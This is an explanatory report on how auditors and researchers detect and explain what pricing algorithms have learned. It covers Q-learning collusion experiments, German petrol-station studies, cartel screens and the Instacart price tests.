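# Auditing and Explaining What Pricing Algorithms Have Learned

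## What pricing algorithms learn and what an auditor can observe

A pricing algorithm is software that sets or recommends prices from data, by following fixed rules or learning from results. Airlines and hotels have used such software for decades, and online marketplaces have since made it available to small sellers. By 2015, algorithms helped set prices for roughly a third of the top 1,600 products on Amazon, according to an estimate cited in the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025).

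The software can cut costs and adjust prices to supply and demand, but it can also harm buyers. A single seller can use it to charge some shoppers more than others, and the algorithms of several sellers can settle on prices well above competitive levels, possibly without anyone intending it. An authority or researcher who suspects such harm has to find out what the software does. If the software learns, they have to work out a strategy that its programmers never wrote down.

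### Four kinds of pricing software

A rule-based algorithm applies instructions that a person wrote, such as "charge one cent less than the cheapest rival, but never less than cost plus 10%". Anyone who reads the rule knows the strategy. Cartels can use such rules too. Online poster sellers in Britain, for example, explicitly agreed to coordinate their prices on Amazon, then used simple pricing software to carry out the agreement.

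In the revenue-management software that airlines and hotels use, one module estimates from past sales how buyers respond to price, and another uses that estimate to compute the most profitable price. The estimation module often leaves out rivals and treats the seller as a monopolist, as Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) note in *Algorithmic Collusion*.

Learning algorithms can set prices without a model of demand. The simplest, called bandit algorithms, try out prices, record the profit from each and shift towards those that earned the most. Reinforcement learning also takes account of the current situation, such as the prices all sellers charged last period, and values a price by the later profit it leads to as well as the profit it earns now. It produces a policy, which is a rule that gives a price for each situation the algorithm can observe.

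Language-model agents are the newest kind of pricing algorithm. A written prompt sets their objective, and they keep their notes in ordinary language. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, mention two real uses: Project Vend, in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude set prices in a small shop, and Delta Air Lines' use of generative AI for some of its domestic fares. Prices can depend heavily on how a seller deploys the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested agents against copies of themselves. Agents that read the raw history of their own and their rival's prices and posted a price every period could hold prices above the competitive level, while the prices of agents that worked from summaries and only periodically issued a probability distribution over prices drifted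 down towards it. An auditor who examined only the model and the prompt would have missed this difference.

### How Q-learning works

Much of the laboratory evidence on learned collusion comes from Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table of the long-run value of each price in each situation. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) set the design that many later experiments copy. Two sellers each choose among 15 prices, based only on the pair of prices from the previous period. There are 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, so each seller's table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. Every entry starts at the value the price would have if the rival chose its prices at random.

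1. The seller looks up the row for the current situation, *s*.
2. With probability ε it picks a price at random. Otherwise it picks the price with the highest entry in the row.
3. Both prices take effect. The seller observes its profit, π, and the new situation, *s′*.
4. It revises the one entry it has just used, and leaves the rest of the table alone:

new Q(*s*, *p*) = (1 − α) × old Q(*s*, *p*) + α × (π + δ × highest entry in row *s′*)

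The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the entry. The discount factor δ sets how much the next period counts relative to this one. In an example with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the entry for some price cut starts at 6.00. The seller tries the cut, earns 0.41 and moves to a situation whose best entry is 5.00. The term in brackets is 0.41 + 0.95 × 5.00 = 5.16, and the new entry is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × 5.16 = 5.87. In the market described below, 0.41 is more than a seller earns per period under joint monopoly pricing, but the entry still falls because the cut leads to a less valuable situation.

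Q-learning can reject a price that earns well now and badly later, which is how a program that pursues only its own profit can come to avoid price cuts. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, use this foresight to explain why Q-learning behaves differently from many other learners. They consider a broad class of learners that give up any price that has almost always done worse than some other price. They prove that two such learners end up close to the competitive price, even when they remember past prices. Q-learning falls outside this theorem because of its foresight. Nisan and Zerah also prove that another kind of learner can reach collusive prices in a market where every buyer must buy from one of the two sellers. These learners guarantee only to do about as well, in the long run, as the best single fixed price would have done.

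The probability that a seller picks a price at random falls over time, with ε = e^(−βt) after *t* periods. In the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues, β is 4 × 10⁻⁶, so a seller still picks at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2% of the time after a million. They treat learning as complete when neither seller's preferred price has changed, in any situation, for 100,000 periods. No theorem guarantees this, since each seller is learning about a rival that is also changing, but nearly all their runs met this criterion. Researchers can then study the frozen policy, the learned policy with learning and random experimentation switched off.

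Q-learning may not represent commercial pricing software well. The 2025 survey by Bichler and colleagues finds little evidence that sellers commonly use it. It is also slow, with a fairly typical run taking 850,000 periods, or 97 years at one price change an hour. A seller could train the software in simulation first, though, or use a faster method. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) finds that another kind of reinforcement learner can reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods. I would treat the Q-learning results as good evidence that pricing algorithms can learn to set collusive prices, but as weak evidence of how often they do.

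### The standard test market

Most of these experiments use one simulated market. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products, and each buyer takes one of the two or buys nothing. Seller 1's share of buyers follows what economists call logit demand:

q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) ÷ (e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ))

Here *a* = 2 is the quality of each product, and a₀ = 0 is the value of buying nothing. The parameter μ = 0.25 measures how different the products seem to buyers; as it approaches zero, the cheaper seller takes the whole market. Each unit costs *c* = 1 to supply, so a seller's profit per period is (p − 1) × q.

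The competitive price is the one-period Nash equilibrium, at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone. A small price rise earns a little more from each of the *q* buyers who stay, and loses the margin p − c on those who leave. Under logit demand, buyers leave at a rate of q(1 − q)/μ per unit of price. Gain and loss balance when

p − c = μ ÷ (1 − q)

With equal prices, the solution is p ≈ 1.473. Each seller serves 47.1% of buyers, and the margin is 0.25 ÷ 0.529 ≈ 0.473. Nisan and Zerah give an equivalent formula, but their μ is the inverse of this one, so the same market has μ = 4 in their notation.

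The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit. If both raise prices together, neither loses buyers to the other, and the only way out for a buyer is to buy nothing. The condition becomes

p − c = μ ÷ (1 − 2q)

and its solution is p ≈ 1.925. Any price above 1.473 is supracompetitive. The table adds an intermediate price, 1.77, which is close to what Q-learning sellers typically reach.

| Price charged by both | Buyers per seller | Buyers who go without | Profit per seller | Index by price | Index by profit |
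|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (competitive) | 47.1% | 5.7% | 0.2229 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.77 | 41.7% | 16.6% | 0.3210 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 36.5% | 27.0% | 0.3375 | 1 | 1 |

### Two versions of the collusion index

The last two columns give the collusion index, which places an outcome between the competitive level, 0, and the monopoly level, 1:

(observed − competitive) ÷ (monopoly − competitive)

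Some papers apply this formula to profits and others to prices. At a common price of 1.77, the profit version gives (0.3210 − 0.2229) ÷ (0.3375 − 0.2229) ≈ 0.86, and the price version gives (1.77 − 1.473) ÷ (1.925 − 1.473) ≈ 0.66. The profit version is higher because the first price increases above the competitive price add a lot of profit, while the last ones before the monopoly price add almost none. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) report the same effect in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, where a price halfway between the benchmarks scores 0.70 by profit.

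Calvano and colleagues report an average index of about 0.85, measured by profit. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) replicates the experiment and reports 0.668, measured by price. The sellers in the two studies were charging much the same prices, since a steady common price that scores 0.668 by price scores about 0.865 by profit. Comparing the two reported figures directly could make the replication seem to have found much weaker collusion.

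Other papers report how far prices stand above the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues, for example, find prices 22% above it for two patient language-model sellers. A markup of that size can be large relative to what a monopolist would charge. In the market described above, the monopoly price is only 31% above the competitive one.

Low scores also need careful interpretation. With 15 evenly spaced prices, the exact competitive price is not available, and two sellers who both round up to the next available price score 0.12 on the profit version of the index, even though they are competing as hard as the available prices allow. The bigger problem outside the laboratory is that both versions of the index require knowledge of costs and demand that an auditor seldom has.

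### Tacit collusion and punishment

Sellers who face each other repeatedly can keep prices high through their reactions to one another, without any agreement or communication. Economists call this tacit collusion. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, attributes it to the fear of retaliation. Each seller leaves its price where it is because it expects that a cut would bring lower prices from its rival later. A strategy that makes price cuts unprofitable in this way is called a reward-punishment scheme.

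The standard market can supply the arithmetic. Suppose both sellers charge 1.925 and earn 0.3375 each. If one of them cuts its price while the other stays put, its best choice is 1.662, which lifts its profit for that period to 0.412. The gain is 0.074. Suppose the rival responds by charging the competitive price from the next period onwards, for good. The seller that made the cut can then earn no more than 0.2229 a period, which is 0.1146 less than before. Discounted to the present, those losses add up to

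0.1146 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 0.1146 × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

At δ = 0.95 the total is 2.18, nearly thirty times the gain. The loss equals the gain at a δ of about 0.39, close to the threshold of about 0.40 that Calvano and colleagues give for this market. Sellers less patient than that would cut their prices for the quick profit. Deterring a patient seller doesn't require a permanent price war. At δ = 0.95, a single period of competitive prices costs the seller 0.109, more than it gained by cutting its price.

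Ivaldi and colleagues make the same comparison for identical products, where a seller that undercuts takes the whole market. Two sellers then need a δ of at least 0.5 to sustain collusion, and three need 0.67, which is one reason collusion gets harder with more sellers. Ivaldi and colleagues add that the threat of retaliation is credible only if retaliating is in the punisher's own interest once a price cut has happened.

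A price drop after a rival's cut is weak evidence of punishment by itself. *Algorithmic collusion* (Dorner, 2021) distinguishes costly punishment, which sacrifices the punisher's own immediate profit, from the response any self-interested competitor would make. In the example, a seller that cared only about the current period and expected its rival to stay at 1.662 would drop its price from 1.925 to 1.555. Only a cut below 1.555 would sacrifice current profit to hurt the rival.

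### What an auditor can see

An audit is a systematic examination of what an algorithm does, usually against a standard such as a law or a competitive benchmark. An explanation describes why the algorithm produces its outputs, in terms of which inputs it relies on and how it uses them. Some algorithms are simple enough to understand by reading them. For the rest, an analyst has to build an explanation afterwards, from the algorithm's observable behavior or from the software's internals.

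An Australian case shows that an audit can establish what an algorithm does even when experts disagree about why. The OECD background note *Algorithmic Competition* (2023) describes how Australia's consumer regulator sued the hotel-comparison site Trivago after obtaining the code and data behind its ranking of offers. Each side hired an expert to determine which inputs most influenced the ranking. The experts used different methods and reached different conclusions, but they agreed that the top offer was not the cheapest in about 66% of listings. The court found that Trivago had misled consumers and fined it A$44.7 million.

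How much an auditor can do depends on access. Eschenbaum and Meylahn distinguish three levels: a price history, the ability to query frozen policies, and full access to code and training data. A finer division is useful here, partly because language models produce kinds of evidence that older software does not.

| Evidence | What an auditor can do with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public prices | Collect prices from websites, pose as different shoppers, follow sellers' reactions over time | Costs and demand stay hidden, and so do the policy's responses to situations that never arose |
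| A seller's own records | Calculate whether other prices would have earned the seller more | The records cover only what the seller tried |
| Answers from a frozen policy | Ask for the price in any situation, including ones the market never reached | The software in the market may have gone on learning |
| Code and weights (the numbers a model learned in training) | Check the objective and the inputs, and run controlled tests | The code of a learning program describes how it learns, while the strategy lies in the learned numbers |
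| Reasoning text, or chain of thought | Read what a language model writes before it sets a price | The text may leave out what drove the price |
| Activations (a model's internal numerical states) | Train a small classifier, called an activation probe, to detect a concept such as collusion | A detectable concept need not have influenced the price |

More access does not always help an auditor determine whether sellers' algorithms are colluding. According to the OECD note, current explanation methods work better for a single algorithm's decisions than for coordination among several. Unless a programmer has written collusion into the code, an auditor who reads one seller's software may find nothing wrong, because whether a policy keeps prices high also depends on the rival's policy.

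### High prices, strategies and unlawful conduct

Auditors of pricing algorithms may ask whether prices are high, what strategy supports them, or whether the conduct is unlawful. Much confusion in this field comes from treating evidence on one of these questions as an answer to another. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) warns against conflating supracompetitive algorithmic pricing with algorithmic collusion.

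High prices can come from software that simply works poorly. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which learners with no memory, which could not have punished rivals, restricted output even more than learners with memory. They also note that demand-estimating software that ignores rivals can underestimate how readily buyers leave, and so set prices too high. Even learners that reach collusive prices may lack a working punishment. In Frick's simulations, learned punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable in only 36% of runs.

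Keppo and colleagues argue that the distinction matters little for policy, because elevated prices hurt consumers whatever their cause, and authorities cannot verify what human executives think either. Calvano and colleagues think it matters a good deal, because sellers would soon drop software that missed easy profits. Their argument seems stronger on remedies, since a seller whose algorithm overprices by mistake gains from fixing it, while a seller whose high price is the best response to its rival's strategy has no reason to change it.

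Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and courts generally read those words as requiring an agreement. In passages Dorner quotes, Judge Richard Posner wrote that the section forbids sellers to agree not to compete but does not require them to compete, and Judge Stephen Breyer gave the practical reason that a court can hardly order a firm to set prices without regard to how its competitors will react. Two programs that had each learned to punish the other's price cuts could therefore charge cartel prices without breaking this rule. As Ivaldi and colleagues say, tacit collusion need not be collusion in the legal sense, and some researchers now avoid the word "collusion" for that reason.

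A seller acting alone falls under different rules. Some jurisdictions can treat unfair price discrimination by a dominant firm as an abuse, but as of a 2023 OECD survey, no authority had penalised personalised pricing under the European Union's ban on such abuses.

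## Inferring conduct from prices alone at German petrol stations

An auditor who sees only public prices often can't tell which sellers use pricing software. German petrol stations are an unusually good place to try to find out. Since August 2013, they have had to report every price change in real time to a public transparency unit, which shares the data with price-comparison services. Self-learning pricing software became widely available to stations in 2017, according to trade publications. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used the price data to study how the software affected margins, the gap between pump and wholesale prices. They had to infer which stations had adopted the software, separate its effect from the stations' reasons for adopting it, and ask whether any rise in margins came from weaker competition.

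### Dating adoption from breaks in behaviour

Two of the study's authors, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in a summary with the same title. The study tracked four behaviours that vendors' descriptions of their software would lead one to expect:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to rivals' price changes
- how strongly it responded to shocks in the crude oil price
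- how strongly it responded to local weather shocks

A structural break is a lasting change in such a behaviour at a particular date. To find one, the researchers try each week in turn as the dividing line and ask how much better two separate descriptions, one for before and one for after, fit the data than a single description does. The F-statistic measures the improvement. If each description is just an average, then over *n* weeks

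F = (error with one average − error with two) ÷ (error with two ÷ (*n* − 2))

where the error is the sum of squared distances from the average. Suppose that 100 weeks of data on a station's daily price changes give an error of 400 around a single average. Splitting the data at week 40 cuts the error to 320, for an F of about 25. Splitting at week 60 cuts it to 250, for an F of about 59. If no other week scores higher, week 60 is the best candidate for a break.

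A station might change one behaviour for many reasons, such as a new manager. The study therefore counts a station as an adopter only if its best-candidate breaks in at least two of the four behaviours fall within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

The timing of the breaks is better evidence than the 20% figure. Every series has some week with the highest F, even if nothing changed. If a station's four best-candidate weeks fell at random over the three years of data in Assad and colleagues' January 2021 working paper, at least two would land within four weeks of each other about a quarter of the time. Ignoring weak breaks would lower that rate. But random breaks would not bunch in the summer when the software reached the market.

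Real breaks can also have causes other than software. When a new German fuel-price regulation took effect in 2026, seven to eight daily price spikes gave way to a single midday rise and profit margins went up, according to a joint study by ZEW Mannheim and the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics. That change affected the whole country at once, so comparing adopters with other stations in the same weeks would largely cancel it out. A policy change at a single petrol brand would be harder to distinguish from new software.

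### Allowing for the choice to adopt

Stations choose whether to adopt pricing software, and those that do may differ from the rest. A capable manager might be more likely to buy the software and might also earn higher margins even without it. Simply comparing the margins of adopters and non-adopters would then overstate the software's effect.

The study addresses this with an instrumental variable, one that affects the outcome only through its effect on adoption. The instrument is the adoption decision of the brand's headquarters. Brands have subsidised new technology at their stations before, such as electronic payment, and a headquarters is unlikely to make such a decision because of one station's manager. Headquarters' decisions were not public either, so the study used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy.

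Suppose, as a made-up example, that 60% of stations adopt the software at brands that support it and 10% at brands that don't, and that average margins rise by 0.5 cents a litre more at the supportive brands. If the extra adoption explains the whole difference, the effect per adopting station is 0.5 ÷ (0.6 − 0.1) = 1 cent a litre.

A headquarters that rolls out software might rethink its prices at the same time, and the instrumental-variable estimate would then include the effect of both changes. The working paper partially checks for this by using local broadband quality as an alternative instrument, since most of the software runs in the cloud. The estimated effects were similar, though somewhat larger. Comparing kinds of local market is a better check, because a brand that had decided to charge more would presumably do so at isolated stations too.

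### Margins rose where every local rival adopted

On average, adoption raised margins by roughly 15%, according to Clark and Ershov. The average hides large differences between markets.

| Local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No significant rise |
| Two or three stations, of which only some adopt | No significant rise |
| Two or three stations, all of which adopt | Almost 40% higher than where none adopt |

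The study's main argument that the software weakened competition is that isolated stations did not gain from it, as they should have if it had merely predicted demand or wholesale costs better. In the working paper's estimates, isolated stations even lowered their highest prices after adopting the software, so some of their customers may have benefited.

The working paper reports separate results for markets with exactly two stations. Where only one station adopted algorithmic pricing, neither margins nor prices changed. Where both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre and prices by 4 cents, which adds €2 to a 50-litre fill.

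This pattern held across versions, but the estimated size of the effect changed. For markets where all stations adopted, the estimated rise in margins was 28% in a 2020 version, 38% in the 2021 version, almost 40% in the 2023 summary, and 30% in the Marketing Science Institute's notice for a 2024 webinar by Ershov. The 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* still quotes the 28% figure. The versions also differ in method. The 2021 paper, for instance, used three behaviours to detect adoption, including the average size of price changes, and classified about 30% of stations as adopters.

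### What the delay suggests about learning

In the working paper, margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted algorithmic pricing. Frick describes the time scale in a later version as a couple of years. Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign of learning, because a program that followed a better fixed rule would affect margins almost immediately, whereas a learning program needs experience to discover that price cuts are unprofitable.

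The stations' reactions to each other fit this interpretation. Once both stations in a market had adopted algorithmic pricing, each became more likely to respond to a price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. These changes came at about the same time as the higher margins.

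The speed is hard to reconcile with the laboratory evidence, though. Stations changed prices about once an hour, and at that pace even the faster learning algorithms that Frick tested would need about six years. Commercial software trains on historical data before it sets prices, which could shorten that time, but the simulations were not designed to predict a delay of a year.

People may have done the learning instead of the software. Frick points out that in an earlier study by Byrne and de Roos, human petrol sellers also took a couple of years to reach collusive prices. Managers could have needed a year to trust the software, or to notice that the station across the road now matched every price cut. Vendors say that most of their customers let the software run without intervention, which makes it less likely that managers were choosing individual prices, but someone could still have been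 adjusting the settings.

The working paper also mentions that the programs may have made correlated mistakes. If two programs happen to test higher prices at the same time, each loses few buyers because its rival has raised its price too. Each may then underestimate how sensitive its buyers are to price and settle on a price that is too high. This would happen only where both stations had adopted such programs, as in the German data, and it could take a while. The programs would have learned to charge high prices without learning to punish a rival's price cuts.

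A shared supplier could also explain part of the result. Harrington (2024) says that German stations widely adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. A shared supplier could align rivals' prices through the way it designs the software or pools their data. The same problem arises with rental software. Assad and colleagues could not see which program any station used, and Clark and Ershov call for a census of the software. Dorner raised the same uncertainty about an early version of the study and rated it only "weak positive" evidence of algorithmic collusion.

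There is fairly strong evidence that the software weakened competition, but much weaker evidence that programs learned to collude. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* overstates this weaker evidence in saying that the results "strongly suggest" the algorithms adapted their strategies to collude.

### How fast pricing rules raise prices without collusion

Simple rules can raise prices too, as Brown and MacKay (2023) show in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*. They collected hourly prices for over-the-counter drugs from five large online retailers. Two could change prices every hour, one every day and two only every week. Brown and MacKay then modelled sellers that differ in speed and use rules that react to rivals' prices. Prices can rise even in the model's competitive equilibrium, where sellers respond to current conditions but not to a rival's past conduct, so they cannot use reward-punishment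 schemes.

The standard test market illustrates this. Suppose seller 1 changes its price rarely, while seller 2's software immediately charges whatever earns it the most against seller 1's current price. If seller 1 cuts its price, seller 2 cuts too, so seller 1 wins fewer buyers than it otherwise would. If seller 1 raises its price, seller 2 raises its own by less. Seller 1 does best by charging about 1.64, and seller 2 responds with about 1.545. Both prices are above the competitive 1.473, and profits rise from 0.223 each to 0.237 for seller 1 and 0.295 for seller 2. Seller 2 only maximises its current profit, and neither seller has learned or punished anything. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay and Weinstein, 2022) treats this as a separate kind of consumer harm, one that people usually overlook when they focus on collusion.

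Software that only matches price cuts can still discourage them if it responds quickly. Suppose a petrol station sells 5,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents a litre, earning €500. It cuts its price by 1 cent and sells at a rate of 6,000 litres a day until its rival matches the cut, when sales fall back to 5,000. The station earns at a rate of €540 a day before the match and €450 after it. If prices start afresh each morning, the cut raises the station's profit for the day only if the rival takes more than about 13 hours to respond, so the station has no reason to cut if its rival's software responds within minutes.

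Fast pricing rules fit the quicker responses to price cuts in Germany. But in Brown and MacKay's model, prices rise even when only one seller has the faster technology, whereas there was no change in German markets with one adopter. Speed alone doesn't explain the delay either. Perhaps where both stations had fast software, they gradually stopped trying price cuts that were no longer profitable. An auditor can't tell from public prices whether a program or a person learned this. They could learn more by forcing a price cut on the software and recording its response, but that requires access to the software.

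### Later evidence from Sweden and Brazil

*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) uses data on Swedish petrol stations from 2021 to 2023 that record which algorithm each station used and when, information the German study lacked. The Swedish Competition Authority had collected the data for a government inquiry. Only a handful of stations used AI. They changed prices much more often once they adopted it, which supports using more frequent price changes as a marker of adoption. However, their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak in demand.

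This is a weak test of the German result, because so few Swedish stations used AI that local markets where every station had it must have been rare or nonexistent. The findings on ordinary software may matter more. Three of the four major chains used rule-based algorithms from outside suppliers, and in markets with two stations, algorithms appeared to respond to price cuts faster than people did. Fast responses to cuts are therefore poor evidence that a station's software has learned a strategy.

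In Brazil, the competition authority investigated Aprix, a company whose software recommends daily prices to petrol stations. *Premium, Regular, or Collusive?* (Oliveira Neto, 2026) describes webinars in which Aprix told clients, "Lowering price almost never pays off. Resist!" The authority's economists compared price changes at client stations with those at other stations in the same municipality. Using the software was associated with petrol prices about 0.5% to 0.8% higher. The economists called this effect low and warned that the association did not prove causation.

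The Brazilian effect is measured as a percentage of prices and the German one as a percentage of margins, which makes the Brazilian effect look much smaller. In the German working paper, adoption raised margins by an average of 9%, or 0.6 cents a litre. For petrol at €1.40 a litre, that is only 0.4% of the price.

The Brazilian estimate may also be too low, because the comparison group was rival stations in the same municipality, which could have raised their prices too if the software weakened competition. The economists lacked exact adoption dates and used early 2020 for every client. The case was settled in April 2026 without a ruling on whether Aprix had broken the law. Aprix gave the authority its source code and agreed not to require clients to follow its recommendations.

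A lawsuit in California may eventually provide better records. Rico (2026) reported for the Associated Press that a proposed class action accuses Marathon, Circle K and other station operators of colluding through pricing software from Kalibrate. If the case reaches discovery, the parties' documents could show which stations used the software and when they started.

### Amazon sellers and cartel screens

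Researchers have also detected pricing software without waiting for a seller's behaviour to change. In 2016, Chen, Mislove and Wilson published a study of prices collected from Amazon's website for 1,641 best-selling products. Nazzini and Henderson (2024), in *Overcoming the Current Knowledge Gap of Algorithmic "Collusion"*, report that the researchers identified 500 sellers as users of automated pricing because these sellers changed prices very often and in step with other sellers. Those 500 also won the "Buy Box", the default offer on a product page, more often than others.

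This method needs no record of the seller's behaviour before adoption, but it works best on software that follows a rival's price by a fixed rule. It could miss a learning program whose prices are less closely tied to its rivals'. Like the German study, this one had no list of actual software users to check its results against.

Finding the software also does not settle whether it harms buyers. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, a study of online retail, finds that firms cut their prices by 17% when they started using repricing tools, and that market prices fell by about 10%. Suppliers of the tools responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price in the hope that rivals will follow, and the study finds that these work. Nazzini and Henderson describe a commercial version, a "sleep mode" that returns prices to a preset maximum overnight. This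 is a rule written by a person, though the resulting price pattern might look like learned cooperation.

Competition authorities have long used statistical screens to look for cartels in price data. *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (Hespanhol and Aswani, 2020) notes that researchers found higher prices and more closely correlated bids in auctions with known collusion. But correlation is poor evidence of collusion when sellers use pricing software. On Amazon, it was one of the signs of automated pricing, and a seller that keeps undercutting its rival by a cent produces highly correlated prices.

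Hespanhol and Aswani propose a more formal test. The regulator observes prices and outside shocks to demand, then looks for the demand curve under which the observed prices come closest to a competitive equilibrium. Each observation still falls short of equilibrium by some gap. If the sellers are competing, small gaps should be common and large ones rare, so the test rejects competition when the gaps differ too much from that pattern.

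The regulator has to assume a form for the demand curve and for the pattern of gaps, and the wrong assumptions can make high prices look competitive. In the standard market, 1.925 is the monopoly price. If buyers saw the two products as more different, with μ at about 0.60 instead of 0.25, 1.925 would be the competitive price. A single price level can't distinguish the two cases, but observing how prices respond to changes in costs or demand can help.

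Hagman (2024) uses German petrol prices to look for pairs of brands that charge more when their stations are close together. Competition between neighbours would normally push prices down, so higher prices are suspicious, although the two brands might also tend to have neighbouring stations in expensive locations.

Some screens look for communication instead of high prices. In 2013, the regulator of Alberta's wholesale electricity market suspected that suppliers were marking their anonymous bids so that rivals could recognise them. Nazzini and Henderson report that a machine-learning program could identify the bidder with 86% accuracy on average. After the regulator published its concerns, suppliers appeared to randomise the decimals in their bids and the program's accuracy dropped, but within three months it had recovered to 82%.

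## Comparing the prices Instacart shows to different shoppers

A German petrol station charges every customer the same posted price, but an online shop can show different prices to customers who can't see each other's screens. An auditor therefore has to collect prices from several shoppers at the same time to find out whether a seller charges some people more than others.

Personalised pricing means using data about a buyer to set the price that buyer sees. A shop might estimate from someone's past purchases how much they would pay for coffee, or how likely they are to compare prices elsewhere. A taxi fare that rises for everyone when it rains is not personalised. There is little good evidence on how widely businesses personalise prices, according to the *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer-protection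 and competition agency. The limited research the FTC cites suggests that the practice tends to raise profits, and that some buyers gain while others lose. Secrecy is also a problem because buyers who don't know a price is personalised have less reason to look for a lower one.

### Filling the same basket at the same time

Instacart delivers groceries from American supermarkets and handled nearly 300 million orders in 2024. In 2022 it bought Eversight, a company whose software runs price experiments for retailers. Instacart claimed that the software could raise a shop's sales by 1% to 3%, and assured retailers on its website that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment".

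Consumer Reports, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative and the news organisation More Perfect Union tried to detect these experiments from the shopper's side. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests in September 2025, at three Safeway and two Target stores. In four tests, volunteers joined a video call. In the fifth, they sat together in a conference room about a mile from the store, so that location could not explain differences in price. Everyone opened Instacart, selected the same store and added the same 18 to 20 items to a cart. At the end of the session, they took screenshots of the prices, without buying anything, and answered a survey about themselves.

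The researchers received data from 437 people but discarded incomplete or incorrect submissions, which left 193, including 14 from the conference room. Discarding more than half the submissions barely weakens the basic finding that prices varied, because two valid screenshots with different prices are enough to show it. But it could distort the estimated share of shoppers who saw each price.

About 74% of the items had more than one price, and some had five. Among the items whose price varied, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. These differences partly cancelled out over a whole basket, where the gap averaged about 7%. At a Safeway in Seattle, for example, the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93.

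Shoppers also fell into groups. At the Target in Saint Paul, nearly everyone belonged to one of seven groups whose members saw the same price for every item. If Instacart had drawn each item's price separately for each shopper, hardly any two shoppers would have seen the same full set of prices, since 15 items with two prices each allow 32,768 combinations. The software evidently gave everyone in a group the same price list.

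### What the price gaps cost shoppers

Groundwork Collaborative estimates that price differences of this size could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, or 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a household spends on groceries. The 7% is the gap between the most expensive and cheapest baskets, so one household would pay $1,200 more than another only if it was always in the most expensive group and the other was always in the cheapest.

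A price difference can look large or small depending on the comparison, as with a box of Wheat Thins crackers at the Seattle Safeway. About 8% of shoppers saw $3.99, another 8% saw $4.31, 22% saw $4.69 and 62% saw $4.89. The highest price was 23% above the lowest, but only 3% above the average of $4.73.

It's also unclear whether the experiments raised prices overall. Instacart told the researchers that most customers see the "standard price". If $4.89 was the standard price of the crackers, the experiment gave 38% of shoppers a discount and charged nobody extra. But at the Target in North Canton, Ohio, nearly 63% of shoppers saw one of the two lowest basket totals, which suggests that the experiment there mostly added to the standard price. An outsider can measure the spread of prices but not how much the experiments changed the average, because that requires knowing what Instacart would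 have charged without them.

Some of the variation had no effect on what shoppers paid. Everyone at one Washington Safeway saw Heinz ketchup on sale for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some and as much as $5.59 for others. An audit that recorded only the final price would have missed this difference, which matters because a larger apparent discount might persuade more people to buy.

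### How many shoppers a test needs

A small test can easily miss price variation. Suppose that a seller shows a higher price to a random 10% of shoppers. Each shopper has a 90% chance of seeing the ordinary price, so the chance that *n* shoppers include at least one who sees the higher price is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

With 5 shoppers the chance is 1 − 0.59 = 0.41, and with 20 it is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. It takes 29 shoppers to reach 95%. (A test also misses the variation if everyone sees the higher price, but with five or more shoppers that almost never happens.)

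The four online Instacart tests had about 45 usable submissions each on average. If 10% of shoppers saw a particular price, a group of 45 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and the 14 people in the conference room would have had a 77% chance. If only 1% of shoppers saw the price, the chance for a group of 45 would drop to 36%. Because the tests could miss rare prices, the true share of items with several prices may be somewhat higher than 74%.

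Linking prices to a personal trait takes far more shoppers. If 10% of younger shoppers and 20% of older ones saw the higher price, an auditor would need about 200 shoppers in each age group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### From varying prices to personal traits

The Instacart screenshots show that prices varied, which the company did not dispute. In a test like this, that finding is easy to confuse with two others, that prices vary with a personal trait and that the algorithm uses that trait.

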